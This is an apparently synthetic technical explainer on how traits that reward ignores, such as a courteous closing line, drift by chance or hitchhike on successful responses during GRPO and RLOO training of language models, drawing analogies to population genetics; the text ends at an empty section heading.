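# Chance correlation between reward-irrelevant traits and advantage in reinforcement learning from finite batches of rollouts

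## Rollouts, advantages and traits that reward ignores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, to fit models to human preferences and make them better at mathematics and programming. The reward measures only part of what a response contains. Training can also change traits such as tone, length and layout, even when the score does not depend on them. This can happen by chance, because each update compares a limited number of responses, and a trait with no bearing on the score will sometimes be more common among the high scorers than among the low ones.

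Suppose developers give a coding assistant programming tasks and run the code it writes against unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code returns the right output. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of this sort, with a compiler and a suite of predefined test cases. Suppose also that the assistant sometimes ends with a courteous line, such as "I hope this helps, and do ask if anything is unclear." The tests execute only the code, so adding or deleting the line doesn't change the reward. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that rewards for a correct final answer cannot distinguish a well-organised correct response from a redundant or locally flawed one. The courteous line is a *trait*, meaning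 any property a response can have or lack. A trait's frequency, p, is the share of responses that have it.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of B prompts. For each prompt, the model samples G complete responses, or *rollouts*, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its predicted probabilities. The G rollouts for one prompt form a *group*, and the batch holds N = B × G rollouts. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step, for 10,400 steps.

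The trainer scores every rollout and subtracts the group's average reward from each score to get the rollout's *advantage*. If two responses in a group of eight pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each passing response has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing response has an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of the two passing responses and lowers that of the other six.

The formula behind this update is the REINFORCE gradient. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) for the reward. The expected reward on x is the sum of π(y|x)R(x,y) over all possible responses. Differentiating that sum with respect to the parameters θ, and using the identity ∇π = π∇log π, turns the result back into an average over responses sampled from the model:

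$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

The number b is a baseline. It doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so the average of b∇log π is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

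In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for treating the whole response as a single action, since the reward arrives only once the response is complete. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one advantage multiplies the gradient of every token. If a response contains code that passes its tests, a courteous closing line therefore gets as much credit as the loop that made the tests pass. Some algorithms avoid this by training a second network, a critic, to estimate a separate value at each token. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a critic's memory use as a reason to do without one.

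Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm without a critic, takes its baseline from the group and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When all G rewards are equal, the advantage is zero divided by zero. Liu and colleagues follow the usual practice and set every advantage in such a group to zero. Other implementations, including the one in *OR Else* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator. Both methods give zero advantages, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response passes or every response fails.

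REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i - \bar r\right)$$

RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased because a rollout's own reward does not enter its baseline. As the second form of the formula shows, RLOO multiplies the difference from the group mean by a constant slightly above 1 and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The two methods' advantages always have the same sign. In the group with two passes out of eight, a passing response has an advantage of 0.86 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO. With one pass out of eight, the advantages are 1.00 and 2.65, so GRPO puts extra weight on a lone success.

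GRPO also clips updates that would move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on human preferences with an older algorithm that clips in the same way. They found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, so a first calculation can leave it out. The research group Geodesic notes that GRPO and RLOO are equivalent, up to a rescaling of the learning rate, if the trainer makes only one update per batch and skips the division.

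### A trait as one logit

To see what the update does to a trait, it helps to pretend that the network has a single parameter for courtesy, though real networks don't. This parameter, z, is the *logit* of the probability p that a response contains the courteous line, defined as log(p/(1−p)). The line appears in half of all responses when z is 0, in 88% when z is 2, and in 12% when z is −2.

Write T = 1 for a rollout with the line and T = 0 for one without it. The derivative of the log-probability of what happened, with respect to z, is 1 − p if the line appeared and −p if it did not. Both are T − p. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the matching result for single tokens: one gradient step moves each token's logit by the step size, times the advantage, times the gap between what the model sampled (1 or 0) and the probability. The trainer averages such terms over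 all prompts and all rollouts, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes out for RLOO, and for the trait this average comes to

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,(T_i - p)$$

The advantages within each group add up to zero, because the trainer has subtracted the group mean. Any constant multiplied by them therefore drops out of the sum, and p can give way to the share of rollouts in the batch that actually had the line, $\bar T$:

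$$\Delta z = \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,(T_i - \bar T) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{batch}}(T, A)$$

The trait's logit moves by η times the covariance, in that batch, between having the trait and having a high advantage. The same rule applies whether the trait is courtesy, a favourite variable name or a habit of numbering lists. Here η is the *logit step size*, the distance one update moves the logit per unit of covariance. It differs from the optimiser's learning rate because it also depends on how strongly the network's shared parameters affect the trait. If the trait's frequency is p and its logit changes by Δz, the frequency changes by roughly p(1−p)Δz, so the same change in the logit moves a trait near 50% much further than one near 1% or 99%.

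This model is crude. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared related covariance formulas, which predict changes in entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), with real training runs and found generally small rank correlations. The suggested reason is that the formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while the runs used a different optimiser. That test was about entropy, not traits, but the equation for Δz relies on the same assumption. The equation is useful for seeing which quantities matter and how they combine, but not for forecasting a particular run.

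 That is, the equation is a poor tool for forecasting any one run.

### Four ways a trait can stand to reward

What happens to the courteous line over many batches depends first on its *expected* covariance with advantage.

If that expectation is positive, reward favours the trait. A reward model that scored polite answers higher would have this effect, and developers do use such models. Guo and colleagues, for example, added preference-based rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement-learning stage. A trait can therefore be irrelevant to reward in one phase of training and relevant in the next.

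If the expected covariance between a trait and advantage is negative, training tends to suppress the trait. In the second stage of SCOPE-RL, a language model labels each step of a correct response, and the reward falls as the share of redundant steps rises. If the model labeled a courteous sign-off as a redundant step, training would remove it. Change caused by a nonzero expected covariance, whether positive or negative, is called *selection*.

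A trait is *reward-orthogonal* if it varies from response to response and its expected covariance with advantage is zero. Training reinforces or discourages such a trait only by chance. Geodesic, in a toy model of reinforcement learning, gives the example of an assistant that earns the same reward for completing a coding task whether it feels happy or distressed. A trait may not be reward-orthogonal even if the tests don't check for it. If the assistant tends to add a courteous line when it has also written careful code, the covariance is positive and the line spreads by *hitchhiking* on the code.

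Finally, the trait may never appear in training responses. A model's gentleness with a bereaved user, for example, does not show when every prompt is a programming task. T is then 0 in every rollout, so its covariance with advantage is exactly zero in every batch. The trait can still change, because updates for other behaviour alter parameters that it shares. Geodesic calls such traits "unoptimised behaviours" and lists their persistence through training as an open experiment.

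### Zero within each prompt

A reward-orthogonal trait must be uncorrelated with reward on each prompt, even if the two are correlated across the batch. For example, suppose half the prompts are beginners' exercises, which the assistant solves 90% of the time and closes courteously 80% of the time. The other half are hard problems, of which it solves 10% and closes 20% courteously. Across the whole batch, 74% of courteous responses pass, compared with 26% of the others. If courtesy and success are independent on each prompt, this correlation arises only because the assistant is more often courteous and more often successful on the easy prompts. The expected push on courtesy is then zero, because the advantage compares a response only with others to the same prompt.

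An average correlation of zero between a trait and advantage across prompts can also hide selection. A courteous line might go with success on one kind of prompt and with failure on another. Because a network conditions on its prompt, it can learn to be courteous on the first kind and curt on the second, in which case training has selected on the trait in both settings.

When a trait is either present or absent and the reward is either pass or fail, zero covariance on a prompt is equivalent to independence. The expected push is then still zero after GRPO's division, because the standard deviation it divides by depends only on the rewards.

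### Zero on average and the single batch

Go back to the group of eight with two passes, and let three of the eight responses carry the courteous line, placed without regard to the code. Using the plain difference from the group mean as the advantage, there are three possible outcomes:

| Courteous responses among the two that pass | Probability | Covariance of trait and advantage |
|---|---|---|
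| 0 | 10/28 | −0.094 |
| 1 | 15/28 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 3/28 | +0.156 |

The covariances average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, but no individual covariance is zero. The update from this group therefore always makes the courteous line a little more or a little less likely. A larger batch shrinks this *chance correlation* but doesn't eliminate it.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) state in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that for a softmax policy, which turns a list of logits into probabilities, the sampled gradient equals the true gradient on average. This average is over all the batches a trainer might have drawn, but the trainer draws only one, updates the model on it, and samples the next batch from the updated model.

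A run of ten thousand steps therefore gives a reward-orthogonal trait thousands of small pushes in random directions. Some training recipes include a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, but many recipes for reasoning models now omit it. Do the chance pushes cancel out, or do they add up until they erode the trait?

The answer matters to people who hope that a model can learn kindness from pretraining and keep it. Geodesic, for example, focuses its research on the dispositions a model has going into heavy reinforcement learning. If chance alone can erase them, a model could lose its concern for people even if the developer never rewarded indifference, and the reward curve would not show the loss.

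## How one batch credits an irrelevant trait

Take a group of eight rollouts in which four pass the tests and four end with the courteous line, with no connection between passing and courtesy. GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of +1 and each failing response −1. There are 70 ways to place four courteous lines among eight responses, all equally likely:

| Courteous responses among the four that pass | Arrangements | Correlation of trait and advantage | Covariance |
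|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +0.50 |

In 36 arrangements, the courteous lines are split evenly between passing and failing responses, and the update doesn't change how likely courtesy is. In the other 34, it makes courtesy more or less likely. When three of the four passing responses are courteous and only one of the four failing ones is, nothing in the eight responses distinguishes this coincidence from a real benefit of courtesy.

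### The size of the push

The same reasoning applies to any group with mixed rewards. GRPO's advantages in such a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to G. If the trait is independent of reward, every assignment of these advantages to the responses is equally likely. The square of one response's advantage then averages 1. The product of two different responses' advantages averages −1/(G−1), because the square of the sum of all G advantages is zero and expands into G squares and G(G−1) such products.

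Write $t_i = T_i - \bar T$ for the gap between a response's trait value and the group average. These gaps also add up to zero, so the covariance has an average square of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}^2\right] = \frac{1}{G^2}\left[\sum_i t_i^2 - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i\neq j} t_i t_j\right] = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_i t_i^2$$

Dividing by the trait's variance in the group, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i t_i^2$, gives the average squared correlation, which is 1/(G−1). The chance correlation in one group therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{G-1}$, regardless of how many responses pass or have the trait (as long as neither count is 0 or G). The table above gives the same average, since (32 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/70 = 1/7. The same rule holds for continuous variables. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the squared correlation between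 two independent normal variables in a sample of n, whose mean is 1/(n−1).

The trait's logit moves with the covariance. Averaged over the number of responses that happen to have the trait, $\sum_i t_i^2$ is (G−1)p(1−p), so the variance of the covariance in one mixed group is p(1−p)/G. The batch covariance is the average over the B groups. Only the share m of groups with mixed rewards contributes, and so

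$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{batch}}(T,A)\right] = \frac{m\,p(1-p)}{BG}$$

This formula assumes that the trait is equally frequent on every prompt. If its frequency varies, p(1−p) is replaced by its average over the prompts that give mixed groups.

| Rollouts | Standard deviation of the correlation | Standard deviation of the covariance, p = 50% | The same, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 8 | 0.378 | 0.177 | 0.106 |
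| One group of 16 | 0.258 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| One group of 64 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Batch of 512, every group mixed | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.013 |

If courtesy really did help, so that courteous responses passed 55% of the time and the others 50%, the expected covariance would be about 0.024. That is barely more than one standard deviation of the covariance that arises by chance in a batch of 512, so a single batch is a poor guide even to real effects of this size. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports a much lower signal-to-noise ratio in gradients from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than in those from supervised fine-tuning.

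With a logit step size η of 1, a typical chance push of 0.022 would move a trait from 50% of responses to about 50.6% or 49.4%.

### Which groups take part

A unanimous group, in which every response passes or every response fails, gives no push. If each rollout on a prompt passes with probability q, the chance of a unanimous group is $q^G + (1-q)^G$, and m is 1 minus the average of this chance over prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the formula with a simplified run on 6,000 simulated prompts, each represented by a single logit, and finds that they match closely (R² = 0.999).

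Unanimous groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero reward variance in 58.77% of 16,882 recorded steps from a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The proportion rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. If m is therefore about 0.41, the standard deviation for a batch of 512 falls from 0.022 to 0.014. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were unanimous at the low point of training, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.009.

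Wasted groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, don't reinforce or discourage irrelevant traits, but developers have good reason to get rid of such groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with fresh samples, which brings m to 1. Liu and colleagues give hard problems a chain of sub-questions with partial credit, so a group can contain different rewards even when no final answer is correct. Larger groups are also more likely to contain different rewards. On a prompt that the model passes 95% of the time, 34% of groups of eight are mixed, compared with 96% of groups of 64. If a trainer uses 512 rollouts on such prompts in both cases, moving to the larger groups nearly triples the variance of the chance push.

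Grading errors can also produce mixed rewards in a group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) considers eight correct solutions and a grader that independently fails each correct solution 5% of the time. The group receives mixed rewards with probability 0.34, even though the solutions don't differ in correctness. Sakib proposes using the same random draws for grader errors and tool faults across all rollouts in a group, so that the grader in this example fails all eight solutions or none. At eight checkpoints, sharing the draws lowered gradient variance by 21 to 30% for grader errors and 40 to 63% for tool faults, but Sakib also constructs a case in which sharing more than doubles the variance. Sharing the draws also can't prevent a courteous line from coinciding with a correct solution.

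*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, because they dilute the expected signal. Before any division by the standard deviation, random error multiplies the expected signal by J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. One language-model grader in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J was about 0.5. Chance correlation doesn't shrink in the same way. GRPO rescales the advantages in every mixed group to the same spread, even if half of the differences in reward come from grading errors, so chance still reinforces or discourages an irrelevant trait as strongly as usual, while useful traits are reinforced less.

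### Advantages without the division

Without the division, as in RLOO, the spread of rewards on each prompt affects the size of the push. For a trait that is independent of reward, and prompts with pass rate q, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{batch}}(T,A)\right] = \frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{B(G-1)}$$

There is no separate factor m, because unanimous groups already count as groups with zero spread.

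The formula above is a special case of a result in Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026). *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* splits the mean squared error of the whole RLOO gradient into three terms, $c_1/B + c_2/(BG) + c_3/(BG(G-1))$. The first comes from differences between prompts in their expected gradients, and the other two come from chance in which responses the model samples. For a reward-orthogonal trait, $c_1$ is zero because the expected push is zero on every prompt. Both $c_2$ and $c_3$ equal p(1−p)q(1−q), and the terms add up to that formula.

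Gong and colleagues also estimated these quantities on five reasoning tasks, using only part of each network's parameters. The ratio $c_3/c_2$ was between 0.91 and 1.01, close to 1, the value for an irrelevant trait. $c_3$ was between 7 and 507 times as large as $c_1$, so sampling luck contributed far more variance per response than differences between prompts did.

The next table compares the two methods for a trait at 50%, in a batch of 512 rollouts with groups of eight, when every prompt has the same pass rate.

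| Pass rate | Standard deviation with division (GRPO) | Without division (RLOO) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.022 | 0.012 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.007 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 0.009 | 0.003 | 2.6 |

The ratio isn't constant, so a developer can't cancel it by changing the learning rate. Division modestly increases the relative weight of prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always passes. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the multiplier 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, in training with groups of eight. Among groups with mixed rewards, it averaged 2.84 for prompts that the model was slow to learn and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of about 17%. But the slow prompts produced mixed groups at only 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for the easy ones. In the simplified run in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prompts with pass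 rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of gradient mass with division and 14.3% without it.

### The lone lucky winner

Division matters most visibly when a single response in the group succeeds. With one pass in eight, the winner's advantage is 2.65 and each of the other seven responses gets −0.38. The 2.65 applies to everything in the winning answer, down to a pointless comment or a courteous line. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation, with G−1 in place of G, make all these numbers about 6% smaller. Sakib's lone wrongly failed response among eight correct ones accordingly gets −2.47, and its siblings +0.35.)

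It would be natural to conclude that lopsided groups are noisier for irrelevant traits than balanced ones. They aren't. When four of the eight responses are courteous and only one passes, the correlation is +0.378 if the winner is courteous and −0.378 if it is curt. It is never zero, unlike in the balanced group, but it never reaches 0.5 or 1 either. The possibilities compare as follows:

| Passes in the group | Correlation when 4 of 8 responses have the trait | Correlation when 1 of 8 has it |
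|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0 (51%), ±0.5 (46%), ±1 (3%) | ±0.378 (50% each way) |
| 1 of 8 | ±0.378 (50% each way) | +1 (12.5%), −0.143 (87.5%) |

The variance is 1/7 in all four cells because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation fixes the sum of squared advantages at G in every mixed group. Group composition therefore changes the shape of the noise distribution but not its variance. In a group with a single winner, that rollout has a large weight and the other seven have small ones.

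The odds are most lopsided in the bottom right cell, where a rare trait in a group with one winner usually loses a little and occasionally gains a lot. Averaging over 64 groups removes most of this lopsidedness, because the sum of many independent pushes is close to normally distributed, but it persists for very rare traits. For example, a phrase that appears in 1% of responses turns up in about five of 512, and the advantages of those five responses determine nearly the whole push.

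### Spurious advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, treat the lone winner as a defect of the algorithm. Their concern is a model that reaches the right answer by guessing. They divide the probability of a correct answer into a part from reasoning, r, and a part from everything else:

$$q = r + (1-r)\,g$$

Here g is the chance that an answer is correct when the model has not reasoned its way to it, which is 1/4 for a blind guess among four options. If a model reasons its way to the answer on 10% of attempts, it answers correctly 32.5% of the time, and reasoning accounts for only 31% of its correct answers. GRPO gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the answers are correct. The *spurious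 advantage* is the part of this advantage that comes from correct answers reached without reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions are the clearest case, but Wang and colleagues find similar conditions elsewhere. In the MATH training set, 56% of problems have answers from small sets, such as the whole numbers between −10 and 10. Agents that search the web can also stumble on an answer after several useless searches, and get full credit for those searches. The paper's claim that uniform guessing among the ten most common answers would score 20.6% on the MATH training set looks wrong, because always giving the most common answer, "2", scores only 2.69%. The 20.6% must be the share of problems that the ten answers together cover, so a uniform guesser would score about a tenth of that.

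Unlike courtesy, guessing has a negative expected covariance with advantage when reasoning succeeds more often, so training selects against it. A lucky guess can reinforce guessing within its own group, but unlucky guesses outweigh it over many groups. Spurious advantage then makes learning noisier without favoring guessing on average. Lucky guesses are a greater concern when the model cannot yet reason better than it can guess, because training then doesn't consistently discourage guessing.

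The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one $-n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the group. In a group of eight, the only correct response gets 1 instead of the 2.65 it would get under GRPO, but the only wrong response gets −7 instead of −2.65. For an irrelevant trait, the variance of the push in a mixed group is $n^+/n^-$ times what it is under GRPO, so it is a seventh as large with one correct response and seven times as large with one wrong response. SignBalance therefore reduces chance credit on hard prompts and increases it on easy ones.

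Wang and colleagues report that a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 36.61% accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks with SignBalance, compared with 34.24% with GRPO and 36.27% with DAPO. The gains over GRPO were concentrated in multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 29.53% to 35.43% on AQuA and from 65.62% to 71.88% on SAT-Math. The SAT-Math gain probably amounts to four questions, since all the reported scores on that test are multiples of 1/64. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has open answers, fell from 56.60% to 53.60%. With 3 billion parameters, the average gain shrank to about one point. A search agent with 7 billion parameters averaged 37.80% over six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.44% for the best earlier method.

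These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate the results for every method. In plots of accuracy over training, the multiple-choice gains last beyond a single checkpoint. But the experiments didn't track any trait irrelevant to the answer, so they give no evidence about whether SignBalance protects courtesy.

In *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) use the size of the advantage as an extra weight, so that a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly. They regard such answers as valuable exploration because a path that seldom succeeds may be one the model has only begun to discover. Whether rare successes should get this much weight depends on how often they reflect a better method for the prompt. A courteous line at the end of the answer gets the same credit whether the success was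 a discovery or a fluke.

### Thousands of traits at once

A response has thousands of traits that the tests ignore, such as whether it includes a greeting, whether its variable names are long or short, and whether its spelling is British or American. In a batch of 512, the chance correlation of any one of these traits with advantage is typically about 0.044, but the largest among them is likely to be much higher.

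With N rollouts, each chance correlation is approximately a normal variable divided by √N. The probability that a standard normal variable lies beyond z falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among K independent traits, about one will lie beyond z when $K e^{-z^2/2}$ is around 1, and so

$$\max_k |\mathrm{corr}_k| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{N}}$$

For 10,000 traits and 512 rollouts, the approximation gives a largest correlation of 0.19, more than four times the typical value. This is slightly too high, since the median of the largest correlation under the normal distribution is near 0.18.

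Statisticians know the problem from genetics, where a study may compare tens of thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred people. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) proved in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* that, for independent variables and large enough samples, the largest squared chance correlation, multiplied by the sample size, behaves like the largest of K squared normal variables. One of their examples uses 47,292 gene-expression measurements from each of 90 people. If those measurements were independent of each other and irrelevant to the outcome, the formula above would predict that the largest correlation with the outcome was about 0.49. The theorem formally requires much larger samples than a training batch, and very rare traits have less smooth distributions than the normal, so 0.19 is a rough estimate.

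Real traits also overlap. For example, a response with a greeting is more likely to have a sign-off. Overlap reduces the effective number of independent traits, K, but the maximum correlation falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K. With 1,000 independent traits instead of 10,000, the maximum would still be 0.16. Fan and colleagues saw only a weak effect when they simulated 1,000 variables and made half of them strongly correlated with each other. Combining traits has the opposite effect to overlap, because the best-fitting combination of several irrelevant traits correlates with the outcome more strongly than the best single trait, and a network's update can shift such combinations.

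In almost every batch, some irrelevant trait gets enough credit to look impressive if someone examined that trait alone. For a trait at 50%, a correlation of 0.19 means a covariance of about 0.095 when all groups are mixed, roughly what a real difference of 19 percentage points in pass rate would produce. The next batch is a fresh sample, so if the 10,000 traits are independent and equally common, the trait with the most credit has about one chance in 10,000 of ranking first again, and its new credit is as likely to be negative as positive.

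## Hitchhiking on successful responses

*Hitchhiking* occurs when a trait that doesn't affect the score is reinforced in batch after batch because it keeps occurring in the same responses as something that raises the score. Chance credit, by contrast, doesn't carry over from one batch to the next.

Hitchhiking and random drift can both make useless traits more common, but hitchhiking pushes a trait in one direction for as long as the trait and the useful behaviour tend to occur together. The trait's increase therefore counts as selection, even though removing the trait from a response would not change the reward.

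### A neutral gene beside a favoured one

The idea comes from population genetics. In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) considered a favourable mutation, *B*, that arises in a single individual, on a chromosome that already carries a variant, *a*, at a nearby position. Other chromosomes carry either *a* or its alternative, *A*. As the descendants of that one chromosome take over the population, *a* spreads with *B* and *A* becomes rare, although neither *a* nor *A* affects survival.

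Recombination, the exchange of segments between the two parental chromosomes, can rescue A by moving it onto a chromosome with B. Let c be the chance per generation that recombination separates the two positions, s the reproductive advantage of B, and $p_0$ the initial frequency of B. The gap in A's frequency between chromosomes with B and chromosomes without it shrinks by a factor of 1 − c each generation. When c is much smaller than s, A ends up at a fraction of its original frequency that is roughly

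$$\frac{A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{initial}}} \approx \frac{c}{s}\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

B takes about $\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$ generations to become common, so the formula multiplies the rate at which recombination breaks the link by the time available. In a population of a million with s = 0.1, A falls to 1.4% of its original frequency when c is 0.0001, to 13% when c is 0.001 and to 51% when c is 0.005, by exact calculation. Charlesworth (2008) notes in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* that the effect is small unless c is well below s. In bacteria with no recombination, a favourable mutation can carry the whole chromosome with it.

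According to Barton's (1998) description of the original analysis in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies*, chance determines only which neutral variant is next to the new mutation, and the variant's later increase is deterministic. Random drift, by contrast, involves new chance events in every generation and weakens as the population grows. In *The neutral theory in an infinite population*, Gillespie (2000) called the random-looking changes that favourable mutations cause at a linked neutral gene *genetic draft*. These changes resemble drift but occur even in an infinite population.

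Whether random drift or hitchhiking removes neutral variation faster depends on population size. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that in a population of a million, drift would take about a million generations to remove half of the neutral variation, while hitchhiking would take between 4,750 and 491,000, depending on the strength of selection. In a population of 100, drift was faster in every case they considered. The geneticists Tomoko Ohta and Motoo Kimura disputed the importance of hitchhiking. Haigh and Maynard Smith conceded in their reply, *The hitch-hiking effect*, that their conclusion would be wrong if selection were typically much weaker than they had assumed.

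### From chromosomes to responses

In reinforcement learning, the response corresponds to the chromosome. One advantage applies to the whole response, so a courteous line shares the credit for the code above it, much as neighbouring genes share a chromosome's success. Fresh sampling corresponds to recombination. In the next batch, the successful code and the courteous line may appear in separate responses, in which case they get different credit.

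The analogy fails in several places. Chromosomes pass copies of themselves to the next generation, but the trainer throws each response away after the update. Two features of a response stay linked only if the updated network tends to produce them together. Even genes on different chromosomes keep half of their association from one generation to the next, while traits that a network controls separately lose all of it when the trainer samples a new batch. But if a network has merged two behaviours into one, sampling alone won't separate them. Distance within the text matters little, since a greeting in the first line can depend on the same internal features as a programming trick in the last.

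A new favourable mutation usually dies out by chance while it is still rare. A language model is less likely to lose a rare successful method this way, because the method's absence from a batch doesn't remove it from the network.

The speed of the rise also differs between genes and methods. The log-odds of a favourable gene increase by about s per generation, whether the gene is rare or common. The logit of a successful method increases by η times its covariance with advantage, which is tiny when few responses use the method. A new method therefore stays rare for a long time, which gives separately controlled traits time to lose their correlation with it.

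### Three courteous successes

Suppose the coding assistant attempts a batch of 64 problems it has never solved, with eight rollouts for each. Three responses, in three different groups, use a new method and pass. Half of all responses end with the courteous line, and by chance all three successes do. If the method and the courteous line are independent, this happens one time in eight.

Every response in the other 61 groups fails, so those groups contribute nothing. In each of the three mixed groups, the passing response has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each. About half of the failures are courteous, so the covariance of courtesy and advantage in such a group averages (2.65 − 3.5 × 0.38)/8, or 0.165. Averaged over all 64 groups, the covariance is 0.0078. With a logit step size of 1, the share of courteous responses rises from 50% to 50.2%.

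The effect of later batches on courtesy depends on how the network stores the two behaviours. If it controls them separately, responses that use the method in the next batch are courteous 50.2% of the time, like all the others. The expected change in courtesy is therefore zero again, and the trait stays where the first batch left it, apart from random drift.

Suppose instead that all three responses came from one habit in the network, such as acting like a patient tutor who checks the awkward cases and signs off politely. The update strengthens both behaviors together, so every response that uses the method is also courteous. If a share m of responses uses the method and the rest are still courteous half the time, the overall frequency of courtesy is m + (1 − m)/2. The table uses expected GRPO updates, again with a logit step size of 1.

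| Updates so far | Responses using the method | Courteous, separate control | Courteous, one habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 50% | 51% |
| 60 | 5% | 50% | 52% |
| 70 | 25% | 50% | 62% |
| 80 | 92% | 50% | 96% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% | 99% |

For the first 60 updates, the two cases look almost the same. The method's logit rises by only about 0.015 in the first update, but by about 0.38 per update once 25% of responses use the method, and courtesy then rises with it. By update 100, every response passes in nearly 90% of groups, so the responses in those groups have zero advantage. Courtesy stays near 99% because the reward gives no incentive to return to 50%.

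Most real links are probably weaker than this. If responses with the method are courteous 60% of the time and the others 50%, courtesy ends up near 60% once nearly all responses use the method. If the three successes had come from a habit of answering curtly, the same process would have nearly eliminated the courteous line by update 100, even though no test penalised it.

A trait's position in the response also matters, because the model writes from left to right. A closing line follows the code. If the network already adjusts the probability of a courteous closing to the code it has written, courteous and curt closings to the same code earn the same reward on average, and courtesy spreads only because the code it tends to follow spreads. If responses with a greeting before the code are more likely to use the successful method, they pass more often, and the update raises the probability of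 the greeting itself.

A larger batch makes this kind of initial chance correlation less likely. With 4,096 rollouts instead of 512, the method would appear in about 24 responses, and the chance that all of them were courteous would be about one in 17 million. But a larger batch doesn't weaken a link already in the network, just as a larger population doesn't eliminate genetic draft.

Researchers could tell the two processes apart by freezing the model partway through training and sampling many new responses. If courtesy is still more common among responses that use the method than among other responses to the same prompts, the network links courtesy to the method, and courtesy can hitchhike. If the difference disappears, the association arose by chance in one batch.

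### Vestigial reasoning

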